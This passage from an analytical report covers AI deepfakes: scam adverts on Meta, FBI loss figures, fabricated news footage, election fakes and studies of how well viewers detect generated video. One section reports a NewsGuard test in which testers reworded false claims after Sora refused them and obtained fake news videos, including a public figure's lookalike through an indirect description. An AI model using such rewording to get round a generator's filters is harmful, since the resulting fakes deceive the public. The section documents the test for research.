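The same trick works with still pictures. A photograph of a minister beside an invented quotation is even easier to vary than a video, and the account that posts it faces the same strike limit. To the extent that review depends on the advertiser's history, the format of the advert makes no difference.

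Meta's own rules were sometimes the obstacle. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there in autumn 2024, and Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent broke its policies. The rest, according to an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". In April 2025 Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam adverts from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. According to an internal document, the policies at the time would not flag the account, though Meta told Reuters that it had removed the adverts for other reasons. Better deepfake detection would not have closed these gaps, because the reviewers already knew that they were looking at scams.

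According to the documents, Meta's personalisation system is likely to show more scam adverts to people who have clicked on one, because it treats the click as a sign of interest. Someone who clicks on an advert featuring a fake minister is therefore more likely to see others like it.

### What platforms earn from them

According to Reuters, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, a category that includes illegal casinos and prohibited medicines. Reuters also reported a narrower estimate for "higher risk" scam adverts, those with clear signs of fraud. Meta estimated that it showed these to users 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

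Dividing $7 billion by a year of such views gives about $1.28 per thousand views. This is an average over many countries and kinds of scam, and prices in India may differ. But at that rate, the money from the one victim in Kozhikode would pay for more than 100 million views, so an advert can be very profitable even if it fools almost no one who sees it.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the $16 billion estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but did not give a corrected figure. He also said that Meta had cut user reports of scam adverts by 58 per cent over 18 months and had so far removed 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

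Neither of these figures measures how many scams people still see. Reports fall if there are fewer scams, but also if users decide that reporting is pointless. Users had some reason to think so, as Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of about 100,000 valid reports each week about fraudsters' messages. Counts of removed adverts don't distinguish those removed before anyone saw them from those removed after a million views, when removal prevents little of the harm.

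According to one of the documents, dated February, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that carried a higher legal risk, such as those that falsely claimed to represent a public figure, while it expected fines of up to $1 billion.

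Penalty bids can also raise the price of the remaining scam adverts, which, according to Meta's documents, would offset some of the lost income. Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall, but the policy still let probable fraudsters advertise.

Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers is the clearest evidence that stricter enforcement works. Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024 to reach customers abroad, and Meta calculated that 19 per cent of this came from adverts for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent.

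Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had ordered staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. He also said that scams were increasing across the internet, which could explain part of the later rise. The fall by half within six months is harder to explain that way, and Meta could evidently have stopped much of what had been getting through.

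These figures come from one company's leaked documents, and other platforms may do better or worse. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded from fraudsters' discussions in their own online communities that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

### Lawsuits and legal duties

In the United States, a platform's main legal protection is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which online services are generally not liable for material that other people supply. This protection does not cover material that the service helped to create, which is why recent complaints against Meta focus on its advertising tools.

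On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam adverts. The state alleges that Meta helped advertisers to design fraudulent adverts, choose audiences and reach the people most likely to respond, including older people (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It is suing under its law against deceptive trade practices, partly because Meta told the public that it had sophisticated means of preventing fraud. A claim about Meta's own statements is another way round section 230.

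Rhode Island wants penalties, repayment to consumers and an order forcing Meta to address the adverts, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). Santa Clara County in California had filed a similar suit in May. Meta called Rhode Island's case "unfounded" and said the attorney general had refused to discuss what it does to protect users. It said it had removed 159 million scam adverts, expanded advertiser verification and added new warnings on Facebook and WhatsApp.

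Private plaintiffs have made similar arguments. In *Dassanayake v. Meta*, people who lost money to cryptocurrency scams say that Meta's tools helped to create, improve and target the adverts (Levine, 2026, *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit*). No court had approved the case as a class action by early October.

According to Meta's documents, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was investigating the company over adverts for financial scams. After Reuters published its first article, two senators asked the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to take vigorous enforcement action, according to a later Reuters story carried by LexisNexis.

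Some legislatures have written a duty to act against scams into law instead of leaving the matter to lawsuits. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 includes a duty for the largest services to run systems that keep fraudulent paid adverts away from users. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 allows the government to designate industries, including social media, whose companies must then take reasonable steps to prevent and disrupt scams. Under either law, a regulator can examine a company's procedures without establishing how fraudsters made a particular video.

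A British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54 per cent of all payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. A government cannot hold a platform responsible for a scam unless it is known that the scam began there, and the best-known official figures on AI fraud do not include this information.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, mostly from people in the United States. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with total losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of just over $893 million. Investment fraud made up about a fifth of the AI-related complaints but 71 per cent of the losses.

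| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
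| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's $632 million figure measures losses in complaints it labels "AI related", not just losses to deepfake endorsements. It applies that label if the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This includes complaints from victims who exchanged messages with a chatbot, heard a cloned voice or saw a fake video of a billionaire. As worded, the definition also covers someone who put money into a bogus scheme that claimed to trade using AI, even if the fraudsters used none.

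The FBI does not break down the investment losses by medium. It says these frauds use AI-written conversations as well as AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities. The text may well account for more of the money, because a fraudster needs one endorsement clip to attract victims but months of messages to keep them paying. The closest figure for a single medium is the $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" calls, in which fraudsters often clone a relative's voice.

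Like the Hong Kong police figures, the count misses victims who did not report the fraud or did not notice the AI. Victims are more likely to mention AI if they noticed that the video was fake, so the count could fall if deepfakes became more convincing and nothing else changed.

The FBI takes the gap between $632 million in AI-linked losses and more than $8 billion in total investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap could also exist because many fraudsters used no AI, since fake trading platforms and invented profits do not require it.

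The average loss in an AI-related investment complaint was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for investment fraud generally. This does not show that AI makes the fraud more effective, because people who lost more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

The FBI's tables are also incomplete. Each complaint is supposed to have a single crime type, so the AI-related complaints for each type should add up to the total. They add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 too few, and their losses are about $95 million short. The main tables have a similar gap, with no type listed for almost a quarter of all complaints. Some of the missing AI-related losses may therefore belong under investment fraud, though even all $95 million would not change the overall picture much.

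Actual losses to fake endorsements could therefore be higher or lower than $632 million. The figure includes frauds without any synthetic video, and leaves out victims who did not report the fraud or did not notice it. Most of the world's social media users live outside the United States, and the figure leaves out almost all of them, including the people in Kozhikode.

The FTC recorded $7.9 billion of investment scam losses in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people, but this total doesn't show how much of the money involved deepfakes. It is close to the FBI's total, but the two can't be added together because one victim can complain to both agencies.

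### Forecasts in the tens of billions

Companies that sell fraud detection often say that AI-enabled fraud will cost tens of billions of dollars a year within a few years. They usually get these figures by applying an assumed growth rate to a recent total, so the figures depend heavily on which rate and total they choose.

If the FBI's figure of $893 million doubled every year, losses would reach $28.6 billion after five years. If it grew by 50 per cent a year, they would reach $6.8 billion. A forecaster who started instead with all online fraud losses, which the FBI put at $17.7 billion in 2025, would already have a figure in the tens of billions before making any assumption about AI.

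Nobody can check these growth rates against the FBI's data yet, because the FBI did not use the AI label in its 2023 and 2024 figures. The 2026 figures will allow the first comparison, but a rise could mean that more victims had learned to suspect AI. Surveys that asked a random sample of people whether they had lost money after seeing a fake endorsement, and on which platform, would be more useful than forecasts or complaints. They would also count victims who never reported the fraud, although not those who still believe the minister's endorsement was real.

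## Fabricated news footage

Fabricated news footage is synthetic video presented as a record of real events. It can make money as soon as people watch it, because platforms share advertising income with accounts that draw large audiences, whereas a fake endorsement earns nothing until a viewer sends money. A government or political party may also benefit from the rumour even if the video earns no money.

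People who fabricate news footage invent events, make real people appear to say things they never said, imitate news broadcasts, or extend and alter real recordings. One clip can combine several of these techniques, as when a fake bulletin includes a fake speech. Fact-checkers still need to tell the techniques apart, because each calls for different evidence.

### Invented events

A generated clip of a missile strike or a flood has to look as though a bystander filmed it on a phone, so it tends to be vertical, shaky and rather blurred, with no reporter in view. The blur also hides errors in the generated video, and viewers accept it because real recordings of sudden events look much the same.

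On 18 November 2026 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, attacked Riyadh and damaged the tower of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The next day an X user posted a clip that seemed to show the damaged building. In a Portuguese caption, the user cited Reuters for the attack and asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, whether this was confirmed or AI-generated.

Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) appeared a day later. The fact-checkers ran a reverse image search for other copies online and found no well-known news organisation using the clip. Hive, a commercial detector, rated it 99.4 per cent likely to contain AI-generated content. Google's SynthID checker detected the company's hidden watermark and labelled the file "made or edited with Google AI".

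The watermark is the strongest evidence here, because Google's software adds it and cameras do not. But "made or edited" could mean an AI-generated scene or a touched-up real recording, and Lead Stories did not establish which. The image search is weaker evidence, since a real bystander's clip might not have reached a newsroom either.

The attack was real, which made the clip harder to dismiss. Anyone who looked up the attack would have found reports in Reuters and the New York Times, and might have checked no further. Grok was also an unreliable way to check. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Grok failed to recognise 30 per cent of Sora videos that still had a visible Sora logo. Lead Stories called the Riyadh clip viral but gave no count of views. The poster's motive is unclear. The caption may have been an honest question, but posting it also spread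 the clip.

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel produced many more fakes. According to iAfrica, the digital media expert Timothy Graham told the BBC that AI tools can now do in minutes what used to require professional video production. People also reused old footage. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, traced the footage in a 1 March post to an explosion in Tianjin, China, which appears in a video the BBC uploaded in August 2015.

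A reverse image search can settle a case like Tianjin by finding the original and its date. PolitiFact could not do this with posts claiming that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, one of its examples of AI-generated imagery, because an invented scene has no earlier original. The checkers pointed instead to the lack of any credible report. That is strong evidence here because the loss of a carrier with a crew of thousands would be very hard to hide, but it would be much weaker evidence about a damaged house in a village. PolitiFact also warned readers not to call genuine pictures AI too quickly.

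Some of the war clips had no obvious political purpose. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a synthetic soldier standing in snow and ice who tells her parents not to worry, then asks viewers, "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?" Followers can later bring in advertising income, so a clip like this can benefit its maker without persuading anyone about the war, as long as viewers feel sorry for the soldier and follow the account.

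The best-documented cases from 2025 involved Sora, OpenAI's video app. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes three Sora clips that went viral that October as supposed evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The clips drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. Many users seemed to believe them, even though the moving Sora logo was still visible and no forensic work was needed to expose them. Misbar (2025), an Arab fact-checking organisation, listed the year's 12 most widely circulated AI videos, all of which people had shared with false claims about real events.

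Natural disasters suit this kind of fake because few viewers know what the place normally looks like. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) coordinates a network of fact-checking organisations. Its *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe. EDMO partly blames platforms' payment schemes, which reward influencers for posting violent and emotionally charged material.

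Generated clips can also be reused. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a disaster clip that was probably AI-generated and had already circulated after earlier disasters. A reverse image search could therefore expose it, as with the Tianjin film.

### Invented statements

To fake a statement, the maker needs footage of the speaker, a recording of their voice and a script. The method is often the same lip-sync alteration that scam adverts use. Fraudsters use it to show a minister addressing people with savings, but a fabricated news clip may show a president addressing an army.

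On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fabricated video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky at a lectern, telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The hackers also put a false surrender message in the channel's live news ticker, and the video spread on social media in Ukraine and Russia.

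The fake video of Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender was poor by later standards. The head looked too large for a body that barely moved, and the voice was too deep. Zelensky answered with a video the same day, and Facebook and YouTube removed copies of the fake. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a fake surrender, so many people were expecting one. There was no sign that soldiers obeyed it. A better fake might have done more damage, but the quick denial and the early warning would have worked against that too, provided that Zelensky could still reach the public.

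Most of the more recent cases are less dramatic. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page lists a viral video that used AI to make Bill Gates appear to predict a billion deaths from water shortages by 2027. Another video gave Elon Musk a nearly identical prediction for 2030. Reusing a script with a different famous face costs almost nothing, and if fact-checkers debunk the Gates version, people who search for Musk may not find the correction.

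Footage can be faked by changing only the sound. During the 2026 men's football World Cup, people used AI to insert racist remarks into match commentary, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). Examining the picture would not expose such a fake, so a checker has to find the original broadcast and listen to it.

### Imitation broadcasts

A fake bulletin needs a presenter, a studio, a logo and a strip of headlines. Viewers expect news programmes to be well lit and edited, so it does not have to pass for a bystander's recording. The presenter can announce an event without the video showing it, which avoids the explosions and crowds where generators make most of their visible mistakes.

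One such video seemed to show Patrick Christys, a presenter on the British channel GB News, reporting that 43 members of parliament had just resigned. Full Fact judged that it was almost certainly AI-generated. Viewers could have checked the story easily, because 43 resignations would have led every other news programme in the country.

Commercial operators, often called content farms, try to publish as much as possible as quickly as possible, so they reuse news templates with phrases such as "breaking news" and "shocking announcement". DW, the German international broadcaster, looked at accounts that had posted fake news items about Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, and Donald Trump, and found that each had posted several videos in much the same style. The operators typically use authentic footage of the politician and attach their stories to a real debate.

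Fake footage that imitates a real news outlet is easier to disprove than an anonymous street scene, because the outlet knows what it has broadcast and can deny the clip within minutes. When the presenter is generated and the channel is invented, there is no real outlet to deny the clip, which may be one reason why people making fakes do not always imitate a well-known one.

### Real footage, extended or altered

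Someone can also give a video generator a real photograph, or a single frame of real video, and have it generate what comes next. An image of a peaceful march can become a video of a riot on the same street, with the same shop signs and weather.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), by Liang, Ma and colleagues, describes *RA-Bench*, a collection of test videos. They cut 1,830 clips from 675 public videos of real wars, disasters and other emergencies, then gave the first frame of each clip and a written prompt to nine generators, which produced 16,056 synthetic continuations. Reviewers recognised only 52.9 per cent of the continuations from the five commercial services as generated.

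These clips undermine the method that worked on the Tianjin film. A reverse image search may lead to the real recording, with the correct place and date, and a hurried checker may take this as confirmation that the clip is real. The checker can spot the fake only by playing the two versions side by side and finding where they start to differ. If the maker started from a photograph that nobody else had published, there may be no original to compare it with.

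In June 2026, EDMO reported AI-made "proof" that Ukraine had staged attacks. In September, it reported misleading or AI-generated clips of Ukrainians being taken to the front by force. Clips of forced conscription serve Russia's interests whoever posts them, since they may discourage Ukrainians from enlisting and weaken support for Ukraine abroad. They are also hard to dismiss, because Ukraine does conscript men and some genuine recordings show rough treatment. EDMO did not say how many of the clips were wholly synthetic and how many were altered or mislabelled real footage.

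### The 2026 elections

MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes two videos that targeted Democratic candidates for the Senate in the last weeks before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. One imitated a newscast about Sherrod Brown, a candidate in Ohio, and used photographs of his former staff, including Haya Akbik, who had been an intern. It attributed an allegation against Brown to Akbik, who told reporters that it was "completely made up". In the other, a supposed former student of James Talarico, a candidate in Texas, spoke directly to the camera.

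Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, found that AI had probably generated or altered both videos. He called the Brown video "a fairly low-tech fake" and thought the Talarico one was probably generated. Darren Linvill of Clemson University traced the videos through accounts that had earlier shared clips from Storm-1516, a Russian network that targeted Kamala Harris and Tim Walz in 2024. He concluded that the same network was probably responsible. This evidence does not depend on whether the network used AI or hired actors.

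X removed the original posts and suspended the users, but copies were still online a week before the vote, some with hundreds of shares, a small number in a state with millions of voters. More people may well have seen news coverage of the fakes than the fakes themselves, though journalists also reported that the allegations were false.

Campaigns and their allies used synthetic video far more openly. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 adverts with AI-generated material during the election cycle, most of which did not disclose this to viewers. It also describes Republican campaigns and their allies as the main users. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists props from some of these scenes, including defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death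 to America" card. No federal rule governs AI in political adverts (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026).

An advert of this kind is less deceptive than a Storm-1516 video in one respect, because viewers know that somebody is trying to win their vote. But they may still mistake an invented scene of a candidate for real footage.

There is no good evidence that synthetic video changed the result of any of these contests. Ten days before the midterms, Dale Leal said the electoral effect was yet to be seen, and counting adverts does not measure it. Experts had expected a flood of deepfakes in 2024, which The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls as the supposed "first AI election". Meta said at the end of 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social issues had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation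 its fact-checkers rated during the main elections. An effect of a few hundred votes in a close race would be almost impossible to detect, so the lack of evidence does not prove that there was no effect.

Full Fact also found unsupported or misleading claims in ordinary campaign leaflets. At least 14 leaflets from the May 2026 English local elections made such claims about which party could win locally, and all the major parties were among those responsible.

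### How much of it there is

Full Fact published four checks of suspected AI content in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, according to the charity's annual report (Full Fact, 2026). By autumn 2026, AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked (Full Fact, *What's the harm?*, 2026).

EDMO's network provides a longer European series. In October 2025, 210 of its members' 1,722 articles (12 per cent) concerned AI content, which EDMO (2026) called a record. The share was 16 per cent in December (252 of 1,605 articles; EDMO, 2026) and 15 per cent in June 2026, after a dip to about 11 per cent in May. The June count was also 210 articles, but the share was higher than in October because the network published 361 fewer articles in total. On these figures, AI content grew quickly in late 2025 and had levelled off by the following summer.

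Unlike these counts, ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* separates video from still images. It covers 3,876 claims from January to May 2026, using Google-indexed fact-checks from around the world.

| Kind of false claim | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, invented | 948 | 24.5% |
| Old picture or video presented as new | 603 | 15.6% |
| Other picture or video out of context | 521 | 13.4% |
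| AI-generated image | 422 | 10.9% |
| AI-generated video | 322 | 8.3% |
| Image altered by other means or unspecified | 206 | 5.3% |
| Deepfake video | 136 | 3.5% |

Real pictures and videos with a false story attached account for 1,124 claims, or 29 per cent. AI-generated video and deepfakes together account for 458, or just under 12 per cent. Adding AI images brings the AI total to 880, which is still fewer than the claims using miscaptioned real material.

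The comparison is less clear for video alone, because ImageWhisperer does not separate video from photographs in the two rows for real material. If fewer than 41 per cent of those 1,124 claims involved video, AI video had already overtaken miscaptioned video. The monthly figures also link AI to 1,229 claims, more than the three AI rows contain, so some AI material must be counted under other headings.

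The AI video share barely changed during these months, even though better generators were released. In an earlier version of the tally, which ran to about mid-March, AI-generated video and deepfakes made up 258 of 2,189 claims, also just under 12 per cent.

Two of the five most widespread European stories on EDMO's list for September 2026 involved AI, and one of them mixed AI clips with misleading real ones. In June, clips of football supporters in Poland and Spain circulated as protests in Albania against a property development by Jared Kushner. Crowds of supporters can look convincingly like protesters, and posting the clips with a false description requires no software to fabricate video. Similarly, after the attacks on Riyadh's airport, Full Fact found an old video of Dubai airport circulating alongside AI-generated footage.

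All these figures describe what fact-checkers chose to check. Full Fact warns that its own numbers do not necessarily reflect how common AI content is. Checkers may pick AI fakes because they are new and readers ask about them, which would inflate the share. The share could also be too low, because a miscaptioned video is easy to prove false once somebody finds the original, while a good synthetic one may remain in doubt and never become an article. A tally of claims also counts a video with 200 views the same as one with 20 million.

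Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, studied 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages (Agência Brasil, 2026). Of the AI cases, 81.2 per cent dated from between January 2024 and March 2026, and the most frequent subjects were elections, wars and coups. These findings show how recent the problem is, but not how it compares with miscaptioned film.

Many of the fakes that fact-checkers find are also fairly trivial. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI fakes that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times in total between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause or contribute to substantial harm, such as unrest or damage to health, and that the other 46 could do so. These are judgements about what a fake could do, and the sample was a selection of examples,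 so the proportions may not hold for AI fakes in general.

### What generators refuse to make

In October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez of NewsGuard tested whether Sora would make fake news on request. They took 20 false claims that had spread online in the preceding weeks. They left out six about named officials because OpenAI said Sora would not depict public figures without consent. They gave Sora each claim as a plain statement and reworded it up to twice if Sora refused.

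Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt, usually in under five minutes. Most took the form of a news broadcast. Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five, including one of a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. A false claim that US immigration officers had detained a toddler had spread with a blurred, cropped photograph. Sora's video showed the arrest clearly and was more convincing than the photograph.

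Sora refused four of the 20 claims, but with so small a sample, the true rate at which it accepts such claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. It is also unclear why its filter blocked those four. One was that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters, although the three viral Sora clips from the same month showed police doing much the same thing.

OpenAI tightened some controls. On 10 October an indirect description of Zelensky produced a lookalike, but the same request failed on 15 and 16 October. Sora has since closed, so nobody can rerun the test to see whether the other gaps remained.

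The closest comparable later test involves still images. In October 2026, OpenAI's new image generator produced false images of midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). Sora had the same rate a year earlier, but the tests are not equivalent. The image test covered politicians, whom the video test had left out, so if anything the limits on still images look weaker.

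*RA-Bench* offers indirect evidence from 2026 on how often video generators refuse requests. Liang and colleagues used nine generators and 1,830 opening frames from wars, disasters and other emergencies, and their collection contains 16,056 clips. If each generator was meant to produce one clip per frame, the full set would be 16,470, and refusals, technical faults and discarded clips together removed only about 2.5 per cent. The researchers may have repeated some requests after a refusal. They also asked for scenes that could have followed from a real picture, without attaching a false claim, and a service has little reason to refuse those. Someone can add the false claim later in the caption, which the generator's filter does not check.

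## How viewers judge fake video and what it does to their beliefs

People often settle a dispute about an event by checking a recording of it. Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. In 1974 he had to hand over a tape on which he told the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings like this one support trust in what people say, even when nobody plays them.

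### The epistemic backstop

The philosopher Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop", something that catches errors in what people tell one another. Most of what people know about public events comes from others' word, which is reasonable to rely on partly because those who lie or talk nonsense damage their reputations. Recordings add to the pressure to be truthful. They can expose a particular falsehood, as the Nixon tape did, and they make people more careful in advance, since anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini thinks this everyday caution matters more than the famous exposures.

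On Rini's account, a recording can serve as a check on what people say only if it does not depend on someone's word. A painting is only as reliable as the painter, who can move a temple to improve the view, whereas a camera records what is in front of it, whatever the photographer believes. Deepfakes threaten to make recordings more like paintings. Rini expects this to happen through "backstop crises", public disputes in which someone calls a damaging recording fake and nobody can settle the matter. After a few of these, people would treat every recording as a claim to accept or reject, and speakers would worry less about being recorded.

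Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects the contrast between cameras and painters. The paper argues that viewers of news photographs have always relied on the people who took, edited and published them, and on a profession that punishes faking. Deepfakes make that system less reliable, but only by degree, and it has been much less reliable before. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of its supposed crimes, made by putting Communards' heads on actors' bodies. In 1898 an editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" faked. Trust in newspaper photographs later grew because photographers began to treat faking as a professional offence.

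Habgood-Coote also pointed out that a convincing deepfake took many pictures of the target, skill and a lot of computing power. That part of the reply is out of date, because a current generator needs only one photograph and about a dollar. The history is still evidence against the idea that faked recordings must destroy trust in all recordings. However, a newspaper could fire a photographer who faked a picture, a penalty that anonymous accounts on X don't face.

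Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds that better technical quality does not necessarily make a fake more believable. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, raises a problem that would remain even if nobody were deceived. In a standard philosophical puzzle, a man driving through countryside full of fake barn fronts happens to look at the only real barn and correctly thinks "there's a barn". Many philosophers say he does not know this, because he could so easily have been wrong. Matthews argues that someone who happens to watch a genuine video among indistinguishable fakes is in the same position. How far this applies to ordinary viewers depends on how common fakes are and whether people can tell them from genuine videos.

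### Telling generated clips from real ones

Untrained viewers do somewhat better than guessing. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each. Half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and the rest were real footage on matching topics, such as health, the environment and entertainment. Participants judged 62.5 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They took 38 per cent of the generated clips for real and 37 per cent of the real clips for generated.

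*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found a similar average, 60 per cent, among 87 people who each judged 36 silent clips, but the results varied widely with how the clips were made. Viewers recognised as fake 79 per cent of the clips that LTX Video, an earlier Lightricks model, had animated from a still image. They recognised 49 per cent of the real videos that an Alibaba model had extended beyond the edges of the original frame, and 43 per cent of the clips that Veo 3 had generated from text. Each method used a different model and only six clips, so the differences may reflect the models, or a few unusually good or bad clips, more than the methods.

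Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers tend to assume a clip is synthetic, but their figures show this only for real footage of natural scenery, more than half of which viewers took for AI. Across all 36 clips, half of which were AI, viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. Xue and colleagues found no clear lean in either direction. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), however, some people in every group said their video had been digitally altered, even in the group that watched an unaltered one.

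Clips without people are not much easier to judge. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people five-second clips of events such as a match going into a glass of water. The researchers made the fakes with Veo 3.1, guided by a frame from the real video. Participants were right 66.4 per cent of the time. The reviewers of the *RA-Bench* crisis clips did worse, recognising barely half of the commercial services' output as fake.

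Sound did not obviously help either. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge 80 videos with the sound on, 40 from each of two research collections. Participants were right 63.3 per cent of the time on one and 59.5 per cent on the other. Both collections predate current generators, so their fakes should have been easier to spot than current ones.

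| Test | Participants | Clips each | Material | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 18 | everyday scenes, silent | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 36 | film, history and nature, silent | 60% |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 | 20 | physical events, nature, food and sport, no people | 66.4% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 110 | 80 | people speaking, with sound | 63.3% and 59.5% |

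### How well people know their own limits

Before watching the clips, Xue and colleagues' participants expected to get 62 per cent right on average, almost exactly what they achieved. But when they ranked themselves among 100 American adults, they placed themselves 12.8 percentile points too high. They had a fair idea of how hard the task was, but thought others would find it harder still. The researchers worked out the true rankings within their own online sample, so if people who take online surveys are better at spotting AI than most Americans, some participants were right to rank themselves above average.

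Although viewers' average estimate of their own score was accurate, there were large individual errors. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45 per cent right but had expected 59 per cent, while the top quarter got 82 per cent right and had expected 64 per cent. A person's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether to trust their judgement. But 18 clips are too few to measure one person's skill well. If everyone had the same ability, luck alone would produce a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 11 percentage points in the scores. The actual figure was just under 14, so many people in the bottom quarter were probably unlucky as well as overconfident.

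Hashmi and colleagues found more overconfidence. Their participants' confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy, but each participant rated their confidence only once, after seeing every video twice.

Overconfident viewers may be more likely to pass fakes on. Xue and colleagues asked participants how certain they were about each clip and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends. People whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share. About 20 more points of excess certainty went with an increase of a third of a point on a seven-point scale, where the average answer was 2.4. This pattern held for clips that viewers thought were real, but it reversed for clips they thought were AI.

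That reversal makes it less likely that the link arises only because some people choose high numbers on every scale, but it does not show that certainty causes sharing. Participants answered both questions about the same clip within moments of each other, and someone may feel surer that a video is real because they like it.

### What the tests leave out

In all these tests, people knew that some of the clips might be fake. Shi and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that this knowledge changes how people watch. In one generated clip, a burning stick burst a balloon while a stick on the rotating apparatus behind it became two. People who were simply watching looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for AI paid more attention to the apparatus, where the mistake was. Someone scrolling through a feed is more like the people who were simply watching, so the scores above probably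 overstate how many fakes people notice in everyday life.

Laboratory viewers also had plenty of time. Xue and colleagues played each clip in a loop, and Sarfraz and colleagues let people replay clips as often as they liked. The Arup employee watched his supposed chief financial officer once, in a meeting that the fraudsters ended abruptly.

Captions and senders also affect how viewers judge a video. Test clips have no accompanying story, but the fake of the damaged tower in Riyadh came with references to Reuters and to a real attack. A caption can instead expose a fake if the viewer knows that the event it describes is impossible. A familiar sender gives viewers a reason not to examine the clip at all, an effect that tests of anonymous clips cannot measure.

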